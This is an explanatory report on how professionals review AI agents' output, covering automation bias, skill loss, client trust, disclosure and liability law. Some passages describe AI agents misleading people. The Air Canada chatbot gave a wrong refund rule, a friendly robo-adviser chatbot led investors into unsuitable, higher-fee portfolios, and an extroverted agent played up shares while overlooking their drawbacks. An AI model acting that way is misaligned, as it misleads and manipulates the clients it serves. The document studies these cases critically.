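Time pressure gives a reviewer a reason to accept an AI's advice. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%. These changes corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

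The experts adopted wrong advice in about 7% of assessments whether or not they had to hurry, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. The researchers had too few cases for a formal test, so this finding is tentative. If it holds more widely, a clinic that gives physicians less time for each review might see the same number of errors but more serious ones.

Sign-off could itself create time pressure. A manager who adopts it to save time may schedule reviews tightly, especially once most drafts turn out to be good, and a physician who opens the full transcript to check a detail would then fall behind.

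Loss of skill happens more slowly. A professional who rarely makes a diagnosis unaided may get worse at it, and at noticing when the agent's diagnosis is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely.

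The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so other changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. AI also helps while doctors are using it, and raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial that Sánchez describes. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for such a gain if doctors did not have to work without the AI or catch its mistakes, but sign-off requires them to catch its mistakes.

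Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, lack of practice reduces the share of errors the reviewer catches from 50% to 30%. Review then cuts a 10% error rate only to 9.7%, and it adds more errors than it removes if the agent's error rate is below about 9%. The reviewer would still be reading and signing every case, so nobody would notice the decline unless someone measured it.

Professionals can also learn from working with an agent. At Penda, among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered red alerts. These clinicians made each decision before seeing the tool's feedback, whereas a physician who signs off on drafts starts from the agent's answer. This difference may affect skill, but no study has compared the two arrangements over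 several years.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

If review improves weak outputs and harms strong ones, professionals should concentrate on the weak ones. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases, gets 30 wrong and flags 200 as uncertain. The reviewer again catches half the errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs.

| What the professional reviews | Errors remaining in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
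| Everything | 44 |
| The 200 flagged cases, which contain 20 of the 30 errors | 25 |
| The 200 flagged cases, which contain 6 of the 30 errors | 33 |

In this invented example, reviewing only the cases the agent flags as doubtful gives better results than reviewing everything, and takes a fifth of the work. But it is better than no review only if the agent flags its errors more often than its correct outputs. In the last row it doesn't, and the reviewer does slightly more harm than good. Flags should also reflect how much harm an error could do, not only the agent's doubt.

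Breast cancer screening is the best real example of concentrating review on the harder cases. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, software helped radiologists read the scans and selected which scans got two readers instead of one. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with 44% less reading, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers for every scan. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial supports reducing review of the easy cases but not skipping it.

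In the study of 227 radiologists run by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, AI helped the radiologists most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident, and hurt them when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people and AI also did better together when they divided the work, but this is only a correlation.

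A second opinion from other models could help where an agent's own confidence is unreliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with help from ChatGPT, three with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

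This result is promising because the traffic light marked specific recommendations as doubtful instead of warning physicians about all of them. But it may overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, which gave the other models a good chance of detecting them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, so the light could be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

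### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Reviewers could also form their own opinion before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer can't influence it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies that gives this some support. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who took over after the AI had finished, as reviewers do under sign-off.

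Direct tests of having the professional judge first are less encouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first scored 82% overall and those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The dermatology physicians all gave an answer before seeing CORA's, yet they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

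Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians influenced the model. When physicians went first, the model received their answers before giving its own, and in 48% of a sample of cases its list of diagnoses included all three of theirs. When the model went first, this happened in 3% of cases. A physician would be mistaken to treat such agreement as independent confirmation. Designers can avoid the problem by having the agent record its analysis before it receives the physician's.

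Judging first would also use up much of the time the agent's draft was supposed to save, because under sign-off the physician would have to read the transcript and write down a diagnosis before opening the draft. Judging first makes more sense for a small share of cases, chosen because they are risky or because the physician needs the practice.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation that relies on review should find out how well its reviewers perform. It could mix drafts known to be correct and drafts with planted errors into the ordinary queue, and record which ones the reviewers change. The share of planted errors they catch estimates *c*, and the share of correct drafts they spoil estimates *f*. The test needs correct drafts because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only errors.

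The trials with planted errors show that reviewers can be tested this way, but not that repeated testing improves them. Repeated tests might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, or might lead them to look mainly for the kinds of error in the tests. The planted errors should therefore resemble the agent's real ones, including omissions, which are harder to notice than a wrong dose.

A useful test also takes many cases. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 27% to 73%. With 25 of 50, the range narrows to about 36% to 64%. Few reviewers could handle that many on top of their ordinary work, so a clinic would have to pool results across its physicians or collect them over months. The clinic's software would also have to keep planted errors from reaching patients when a reviewer approves them.

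## What does sharing control do to trust between client and professional?

A clinic can test its reviewers with planted errors, but a client usually cannot test her doctor or bank adviser. She has to decide how far to rely on someone who knows more than she does. When an agent joins the conversation, both she and the professional also have to decide how far to rely on it.

The client's trust in the professional, the client's trust in the agent and the professional's trust in the agent can change in different directions. Suppose an agent warns a client that the fund her adviser has just recommended is too risky for her. She may come to trust the agent more and the adviser less, while the adviser, who thinks the agent has misread the client's risk profile, may trust it less. The question of whether the agent "increased trust" in this meeting would therefore have no single answer.

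More trust is not always better, because a client who trusts bad advice is worse off than one who ignores it. Experiments are therefore most informative when they measure whether people trust good advice more than bad, as well as how much they trust the adviser.

### Professionals who work with an agent

A survey in Germany suggests that many people are less comfortable with a professional who uses AI than with the same professional working alone. Lukas (2024) surveyed 444 members of the public and 351 mental health specialists for a master's thesis, *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health*. Both groups rated five arrangements, separately for counselling, diagnosis and treatment. In the fourth, the patient writes to an agent while a specialist monitors the exchange and corrects it if necessary. The table gives the share of each group strongly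 in favour.

| Arrangement | Counselling: public | Counselling: specialists | Treatment: public | Treatment: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, directly | 82% | 94% | 86% | 94% |
| Specialist, from a distance | 70% | 86% | 56% | 49% |
| Specialist who uses AI | 46% | 26% | 38% | 16% |
| AI that a specialist controls | 50% | 20% | 41% | 13% |
| AI alone | 33% | 12% | 18% | 5% |

Strong public support for counselling falls from 82% to 46% when the specialist uses AI, even though a trained person still conducts the conversation. People worried mainly that they could not understand how an AI reaches its answers and that it might give harmful ones. But the survey measured which arrangements people would accept, which is not quite the same as whom they trust, and it did not specify what the AI would do. A patient might object to software that suggests a diagnosis but not to software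 that looks up a drug.

The public slightly preferred an agent under a specialist's control to a specialist who consults an AI, while the specialists slightly preferred to consult it themselves. The specialists' preference matches that of the Swiss bankers who wanted to keep the agent to themselves. The public doesn't seem to agree that an agent is most acceptable when only the professional deals with it.

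The specialists also had less confidence in the agent, rating the expected quality of its answers at 2.39 out of 5, compared with 2.81 among the public. This may be because they know better what can go wrong. Fear for their jobs is a less likely explanation, since most said they did not worry that AI would take over the human role. Age probably explains some of the gap. About half the public sample was under 35, whereas 63% of the specialists were 45 or older, and younger specialists were more willing to use AI.

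Only 13% of specialists had used an agent with patients, most of them rarely, but those who had were more willing to use one at work. Using an agent may have made them more willing, or the people who trusted agents most may have been the first to try them.

Lukas recruited partly through social media and online panels, and 56% of the public sample had a university degree, so the German public may well be less enthusiastic than this sample.

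A professional who accepts help from an agent can also get less credit, as happened to the adviser in the filmed bank meeting with Pius. A client who is happy with such a meeting might still conclude that she could manage without the adviser.

### Why people trust an agent that chats

A robo-adviser is a program that assesses an investor's finances and attitude to risk, then builds a portfolio without a human adviser. Most use an online form. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) compared such forms with a chatbot that asked the same questions in the same order. It reports four experiments with people who already invested privately.

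The researchers mainly studied "affective trust", the feeling that an adviser is warm and caring, as distinct from judging it competent. In the first experiment, affective trust averaged 3.27 out of 7 with the form and 3.90 with a plain chat. It rose to 4.37 when the chatbot also used emoji and short acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!" The later experiments used this friendlier version and tested what people did with their money.

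| Participants | What the researchers measured | Form | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 309 | Share of their stake that people let the adviser invest | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| 154 | People who accepted a portfolio that contradicted their risk profile | 40.0% | 73.4% |
| 259, some with a warning | Share that people put into funds with higher fees, no warning | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| | The same, after a warning | 32.5% | 39.7% |

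The second row is the most worrying. The program offered cautious investors a portfolio heavy in shares and adventurous investors a conservative one. Among the cautious investors, 71% accepted the unsuitable portfolio from the chatbot, compared with 38% from the form. The chatbot's manner nearly doubled acceptance, although it had no bearing on whether the portfolio suited them.

In the last experiment, the program first told people that the ideal portfolio had 30% in actively managed funds, then recommended going higher to beat the market, at a higher annual fee. Some also read a prominent warning that the system might have only partial information about them and might serve the interests of the company behind it. Even so, people who had used the chatbot put more into these funds than people who had used the form. The chat group's share was about four percentage points lower with the warning,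 so it may have helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance.

Trust in the agent also seemed to extend to the company behind it. In the first experiment, people who used the friendlier chatbot rated the financial company's concern for their welfare at 4.03 out of 7, compared with 3.22 among those who used the form. Hildebrand and Bergner's statistical analysis suggests that people warmed to the chatbot first and then to the company, but participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't establish the order. If the same happens in a bank meeting, a friendly agent could improve a client's opinion of the bank, and perhaps of the adviser, even if neither had earned it.

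The meaning of "trust" here is somewhat uncertain. One question was whether the system had "displayed a warm and caring attitude". People could agree that a chatbot that sends smiling faces is warm without believing what it says about bonds. The chat also took 288 seconds on average, compared with 162 for the form, so the extra time may explain some of the effect. What people did with the portfolios is stronger evidence than their answers about warmth, but only the experiment on the size of the stake offered real money, and only to one randomly chosen participant.

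### Whether trust follows the quality of the advice

Every participant in the portfolio experiment received bad advice, so we can't tell from it whether people trust good advice more. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) later varied the quality of the advice in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, and analysed results from 60 people who consulted language-model agents.

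Each participant played an invented investor, such as one who wants steady dividends from established companies. The agent asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four shares one at a time. The participant then ranked the shares, and the researchers scored how closely the ranking matched a financial expert's for the same investor. A score of 1 means the two rankings were identical, 0 means they were unrelated, and a negative score means the participant tended to put the less suitable shares first.

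| Agent | All participants | Agent had understood the investor | Agent had misunderstood the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the investor's preferences | 0.11 | – | – |
| Used the preferences | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Used them, with an extroverted manner | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Used them, with a conscientious manner | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

One group of 29 people tried both the agent that ignored their preferences and the agent that used them. They rated both agents' knowledge at 5.69 out of 7. Their contentment with relying on each agent averaged 5.24 for the one that used their preferences and 5.10 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People made better choices with the agent that used their preferences, especially when it had understood them, but they did not trust it noticeably more.

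A second group of 31 participants compared the extroverted agent with the conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted agent again, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it than after talking to the conscientious one. The researchers found that the extroverted agent used more positive language, emphasized a share's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. The conscientious agent was more balanced but sounded more negative and less certain, and some participants described it as less confident.

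Takayanagi and colleagues warn that people may trust the agent that gives them worse advice, but their evidence is thin. Participants felt significantly more content relying on the extroverted agent only when both agents had understood the investor, and the averages imply that this group contained just 17 people. The researchers also report no significance test for the difference in advice between the two personalities. It is safer to conclude that participants failed to notice differences in the quality of the advice.

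The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. On average it captured 70% of an investor's preferences, while a human expert captured 85%. For the risk-taking investor it captured only 53%, little better than guessing, partly because participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. Current models would probably do better, but they would also sound more convincing when wrong, and clients would be no better at judging their advice.

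A good reason to have a professional present is that an adviser who hears a client mix up two kinds of share can ask what she means before the agent uses her answer. But the client can't judge the adviser's advice, and the adviser may have a reason to prefer the wrong portfolio.

Patients in Boston thought better of AI after talking to Google's agent AMIE. Given the results above, a patient's good opinion is weak evidence that the medical advice was good.

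### Whether control makes people trust an agent

Many designers expect people to trust an agent more if they can direct or correct it. Research on algorithms gives this some support. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites 2018 work by Dietvorst and colleagues among the evidence that people are more willing to rely on an algorithm when they have some control over its decision.

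A preference for keeping control can easily be mistaken for a preference for humans, because a human adviser usually makes a recommendation while an algorithm may act by itself. Schaap and colleagues separated the two in three experiments with 841 people. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each option either left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically with no way to object, and each promised a return of either 3% or 21%.

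Participants did not clearly prefer the human expert to the algorithm. Their average rating was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), which does not differ significantly from the midpoint of 4. Across all three experiments, which covered investing and dating, people's choices depended on both how much control they kept and how good a result they could expect, and the balance between the two varied with the topic.

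People might therefore hand over a decision if they expect to gain enough from it. Keeping control can build a client's trust, but it can also replace it. A client may insist on approving every trade because she does not trust the adviser, while someone with complete trust might not bother. Choosing an adviser who leaves the client the final say is therefore not necessarily a sign of trust.

In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) tested control with a working agent. Employed adults in Germany used it to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version called outside programs by itself as soon as it had the information it needed. The other asked the user to confirm each call.

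Among the 462 people in the analysis, the researchers found no significant difference in trust between the two versions. They also found no significant difference in how far people felt they could decide for themselves, which is more surprising because only one version included a request for their permission. When the researchers combined five ratings, including ease of use and usefulness, the difference between the versions was only just significant.

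With about 230 people in each group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference in trust of half a standard deviation, though it could have missed a small one. The researchers tested the two versions in separate phases, so something else that changed in between may have affected the comparison. The stakes were also low, because participants played a fictional employee on a fictional trip and a mistaken booking would not have affected them. A request for confirmation matters more to someone whose savings are at risk, or who has already seen the agent get something wrong.

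The kind of control may also affect trust. Approving a step lets the user stop the agent, but it doesn't let her improve what the agent has produced. An investor who can move money between funds and watch the forecast change learns something about how the agent works, which she may not learn from clicking "confirm" five times in a row.

Making clients trust its agent is therefore a weak reason for a bank to use confirmation. The better reason is that confirmation prevents trades nobody agreed to, even if clients find it tedious.

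All these experiments gave control to the person receiving the service. When an adviser controls the agent instead, the client's trust in what appears on the screen may depend on what she already thinks of him. If she trusts him, she may be glad that he can correct the agent, but if she suspects him of pushing the bank's own funds, that ability may make her trust the agent less.

### Telling clients who is on the other end

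Clients can only decide whom to trust if they know who is taking part, but companies have a reason not to tell them. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier studies in which customers who learned they were dealing with a chatbot bought less, trusted it less or rated the service lower. But in another study, customers felt fooled when they thought they were talking to a person and then learned it was software.

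The effect on trust depends on how critical the service is and how well the chatbot performs. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2021) reports that when a service was critical to customers, telling them they were dealing with a chatbot lowered their trust and made them less likely to stay with the company. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more likely to stay, perhaps because they were more forgiving than they would have been with an employee.

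Gnewuch and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a person is hidden behind what looks like a chatbot. In a company's customer service chat, software answered when its confidence score was high enough and otherwise passed the message to an employee, whose answer appeared in the same window. Employees stepped in during 61% of chats. Customers are unlikely to notice. People who were shown a recording of such a chat without any disclosure mostly disagreed that a person had been involved, averaging 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

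Over two weeks in 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the chat. One group read at the start that a human colleague would answer if the chatbot could not. A second group read a similar notice only when an employee stepped in, a third read both notices, and the fourth read neither.

| Average per chat | No notice | Notice at the start | Notice when an employee steps in | Both |
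|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in each customer message | 7.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Replies that employees had to send | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |

Customers who knew about the employees wrote more as they would to a person, in longer and more grammatical sentences. The software interpreted these messages correctly less often, so employees had more to do. The researchers estimate that this raised the cost of the employees' work by 38–70%. Customers' problems were resolved equally well whether or not a notice told them about the employees.

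A second experiment, with 288 people, suggests why they wrote differently. Participants who received a notice cared more about making a good impression. Most also said they would want to know about human involvement, and that they would feel fooled and lose trust in a company that deliberately hid it.

Neither experiment measured how a notice affected trust at the time. In the company's chats, customers who read the notice at the start used slightly more negative language, perhaps because they grew impatient with the software once they knew a person was available. The evidence that people lose trust after a discovery comes from their predictions about themselves rather than from observed reactions.

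Even so, the results give a strong reason to tell clients at the start that an employee may read what they write. If people choose their words differently when a person may read them, they care who the reader is. A bank client might type that she is hiding money from her husband if she thinks only software will see it. Telling her when an employee steps in is too late, because the employee can already read what she wrote. Telling clients at the start makes more work for employees, but not telling them avoids some of that work by keeping clients unaware of something that would change what they say.

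### Where stated preferences and behaviour part

People's stated preferences about agents are often a poor guide to how they use them. In Lukas's survey, only 18% of the public strongly favoured treatment by AI alone, yet 28% had confided worries or fears to an agent, about half of them only rarely. Confiding a worry is a smaller step than accepting treatment, and the survey's list of arrangements left out the conditions under which people chose the agent. Respondents rated constant availability as its greatest advantage, and in Germany the wait for professional help often lasts months. Someone who would much rather talk to a therapist may therefore still talk to a chatbot when no therapist is available.

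Schaap and colleagues cite research by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people sometimes said they preferred human advice, but this did not predict whose advice they used. Customers behaved similarly in an experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues. In 97% of the chats, customers did not ask for an employee, though they asked somewhat more often when they learned at the start that employees were available.

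People may also sincerely want a safeguard and then not use it. Investors would presumably say they want to know when a system might be serving the company that runs it. But those who read such a warning from Hildebrand and Bergner's chatbot still put more money into the expensive funds than people who used the form.

An organisation that wants to know how an arrangement affects trust should therefore observe what clients do with good and bad advice. It could do this safely with test clients and invented portfolios. Suppose that under one arrangement, clients follow 80% of the good advice and 70% of the bad, while under another they follow 70% of the good and 30% of the bad. If nine pieces of advice in ten are good, the results for every 100 pieces are:

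| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | 72 | 7 |
| Second arrangement | 63 | 3 |

Clients follow more advice under the first arrangement, so a bank that counted only accepted recommendations would choose it. Under the second, they miss nine pieces of good advice and avoid four pieces of bad advice. The second is better for clients if following a piece of bad advice costs them more than two and a quarter times what following a piece of good advice gains them, which could easily be true for someone investing her retirement savings.

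## Who answers for what the agent says and does?

When a client loses money on bad advice, she bears the loss unless someone else is responsible for it. A sensible principle is that the people who could have prevented the harm should be responsible. Blaming people for something they could not have stopped is unfair and achieves little, because the threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence makes a service safer only if it falls on someone who can change how the service works.

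When an agent takes part in a meeting, several parties usually have some power to prevent its errors. Suppose a bank's agent buys 200 shares when the adviser and client had agreed on 20. The adviser could have checked the order on the screen, the bank could have required a second confirmation for large trades, and the agent's maker could have tested how well it recognises spoken numbers. A fair rule would usually divide responsibility among them. In practice, the professional may take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching, or the firm may deny any responsibility for the agent's conduct.

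### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

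American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software does most of the flying. The autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that went wrong, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

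Sign-off could put a physician in the same position. Suppose a clinic allows four minutes for each case, and reading the transcript takes six. The physician has the authority to reject any draft but too little time to find out which ones should be rejected. If the agent leaves a symptom out of its note and the patient comes to harm, the file will contain the physician's approval but no record of the manager who set the schedule.

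A person can also be partly at fault and still carry too much of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off in autonomous mode. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

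Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and draws on a few famous accidents. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed its software. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. A moral crumple zone is therefore more likely when the operator could, at least in theory, have stepped in, as a physician who signs off on drafts always could.

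### The airline that disowned its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal considered the opposite failure in a dispute over a plane ticket. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but its answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule.

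Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for a refund within a week. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

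The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the company gave misleading information without taking reasonable care and a customer suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal calculated that the flights would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare and awarded the difference from the price paid, C$650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

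The case has a narrower reach than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it was decided by a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. And no employee reviewed the chatbot's answer before the customer saw it. If an employee had approved the answer, the airline would still have been liable to Moffatt, but it could have blamed the employee internally.

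A California statute has since ruled out a similar defence. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as narrow. A defendant can still argue that another person, including the professional who was supposed to catch the error, was partly at fault.

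### How the rules divide authority

Laws and professional rules differ in whether they reserve decisions for a professional, require someone to tell the client about the AI, or make the firm responsible for the outcome. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, covers AI in therapy. California's AB 3030 (AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*) covers AI-written messages about a patient's health. A second California law (GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026) takes effect in January 2027 and covers AI that informs clinical decisions. The table compares these laws with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's rules for investment firms, and an advisory 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association (ABA).

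| Rule | Who must decide | Whom to tell about the AI | What counts as review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Licensed therapist | Client, in writing and with her consent, if AI is used on a recorded or transcribed session | "Review and approval", undefined |
| California AB 3030, messages | Not specified | Patient, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message | The provider has "read and reviewed" it, undefined |
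| California AB 1979, clinical decisions | Licensed provider, for work that requires a licence | No new duty | The provider "retains the ability" to use independent judgement |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not specified, but people must be able to overrule the system | The people who oversee it; a separate article covers users | Oversight by someone able to understand, overrule and stop the system |
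| EU investment rules | The firm, which may automate the advice | Client, including how far humans are involved | Testing and monitoring; nobody has to approve each recommendation |
| ABA opinion, legal advice | Lawyer | Client, before the lawyer enters her confidential information into a tool that learns from it | As much checking as the tool and the task require |

Illinois goes furthest in reserving work for people. A therapist may approve a treatment plan that an AI has drafted, but the AI may not communicate therapeutically with the client, which includes any direct interaction meant to understand the client's thoughts or emotions. An interview like g-AMIE's, followed by a professional's sign-off, would therefore be illegal in therapy even if the professional checked every word of the resulting advice. A therapist also may not let an AI detect emotions or mental states, even if only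 the therapist sees the result.

In return for this authority, the Illinois therapist has "full responsibility" for the AI's interactions, outputs and use of data. That is fair to a therapist in private practice who chose the software and can stop using it, but harder on an employee whose clinic bought it and who cannot find out what the vendor does with the data. The act does allow the state to fine companies as well as individuals, up to $10,000 per violation.

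Other states have different rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, Nevada generally limits therapists to administrative uses of AI, while Colorado and Maine permit AI-written treatment recommendations that a clinician has reviewed and approved. Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI.

California's AB 3030 normally requires a clinic to label an AI-written message and explain how to reach a person. Neither duty applies once a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among the amendments legislators made to the pending bill. The reasoning for it is sound but limited. A doctor who has read and adopted a message can answer for it, just as they could for a letter drafted by a secretary.

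But the law sets no standard for the review and does not require the clinic to record it. The exemption also encourages skimming, because the clinic can remove the label after a quick look if nobody asks how thorough the review was. A patient who receives an unlabelled message can't tell whether her doctor wrote it, studied it or glanced at it. She would know more if the clinic kept the label and added the reviewer's name, which would take almost no extra work.

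Legislators weakened the review requirement in AB 1979 before passing it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that amendments deleted a requirement that clinics take reasonable steps to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI's output. The amendments also replaced a duty concerning the judgement professionals exercise when they approve AI-based decisions with a duty to let them keep the ability to exercise it. A physician who approves every draft unread still has that ability. But the law forbids clinics to let AI independently perform work that requires a licence, so a California clinic probably could not copy the later stages of Utah's prescribing pilot.

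Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This is close to the principle that responsibility should follow control, because the maker and the employer must give the overseer real power before anyone can fairly blame the overseer for not using it.

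Article 14 does not apply yet because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as assessing creditworthiness or pricing life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

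Ordinary investment advice is not on the high-risk list, so an agent that helps a client choose funds probably would not fall under Article 14, although one that assesses mortgage applicants could. The EU's investment rules matter more for the agent that helps choose funds. Under those rules, the firm is responsible for checking that its advice suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. A client who receives unsuitable advice doesn't have to work out whether the adviser or the software made the mistake.

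The ABA's opinion is the most realistic about review, because the amount of checking it requires depends on the task. A lawyer can glance at an AI's list of possible headings for a contract but has to look up every case the AI cites in a court filing. But this flexibility makes it harder for a client or regulator to show that a lawyer checked too little.

None of these rules does much for customers who deal only with a company's chatbot. California's AB 1609, which Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises, partly fills this gap from January 2027. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose that a customer service chatbot is not human. If a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment. Customers can't sue under this law, so enforcement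 will depend on officials.

### Whether a signature protects the client

People who want a named, licensed decision-maker argue that a client needs someone she can question, complain about and sue. A software company might treat an occasional settlement as a business expense, but a therapist who endangers a client may lose their licence and never practise again. The professional also knows things about the client that the software's designers cannot.

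Their opponents reply that a signature without real review protects only the firm, which gains someone to blame while the client believes that a doctor has considered her case. They would place the main duties on whoever designs and deploys the agent, since those organisations decide what the reviewer sees and how long the review may take. There is good evidence that reviewers miss errors even when they are looking for them, and designers can do more about that than any individual reviewer.

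This dispute reached California's legislature in 2026 as AB 2575, sponsored by the California Nurses Association. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United presented the bill as a way to hold corporations accountable. The bill addressed "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. For example, an agent might omit a patient's allergy from its summary, and the patient might have a severe reaction after a physician approves a prescription based on that summary. The software's maker could argue that the physician's failure to notice the omission was the superseding cause.

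If a court accepted that argument, the maker would owe nothing. If the court instead assigned 70% of the fault to the maker and 30% to the clinic, the maker would owe $70,000 of a $100,000 loss. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would have barred developers and deployers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault, or shown that they had taken precautions and given clear warnings.

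A coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed the bill, arguing in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". It also warned that the bill would let staff ignore life-saving alerts and make it risky for employers to correct those workers, because another part protected workers from retaliation for overriding an AI or relying on it.

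The coalition's warning about overrides had some merit, since a nurse who dismisses a correct alert can do as much harm as one who follows a wrong one. But legislators amended the text after the letter, and the final version kept every worker's duty to meet the ordinary standard of care. The claim about full responsibility is weaker, because a hospital that chooses the software, sets its alerts and decides how many patients each nurse looks after has much of the control and should have much of the responsibility.

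Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he objected to the standard of proof for retaliation and to asking the state's labor commissioner to judge medical care. Those objections concern the employment half of the bill, so the veto does not settle who should pay when a clinician misses an AI's mistake.

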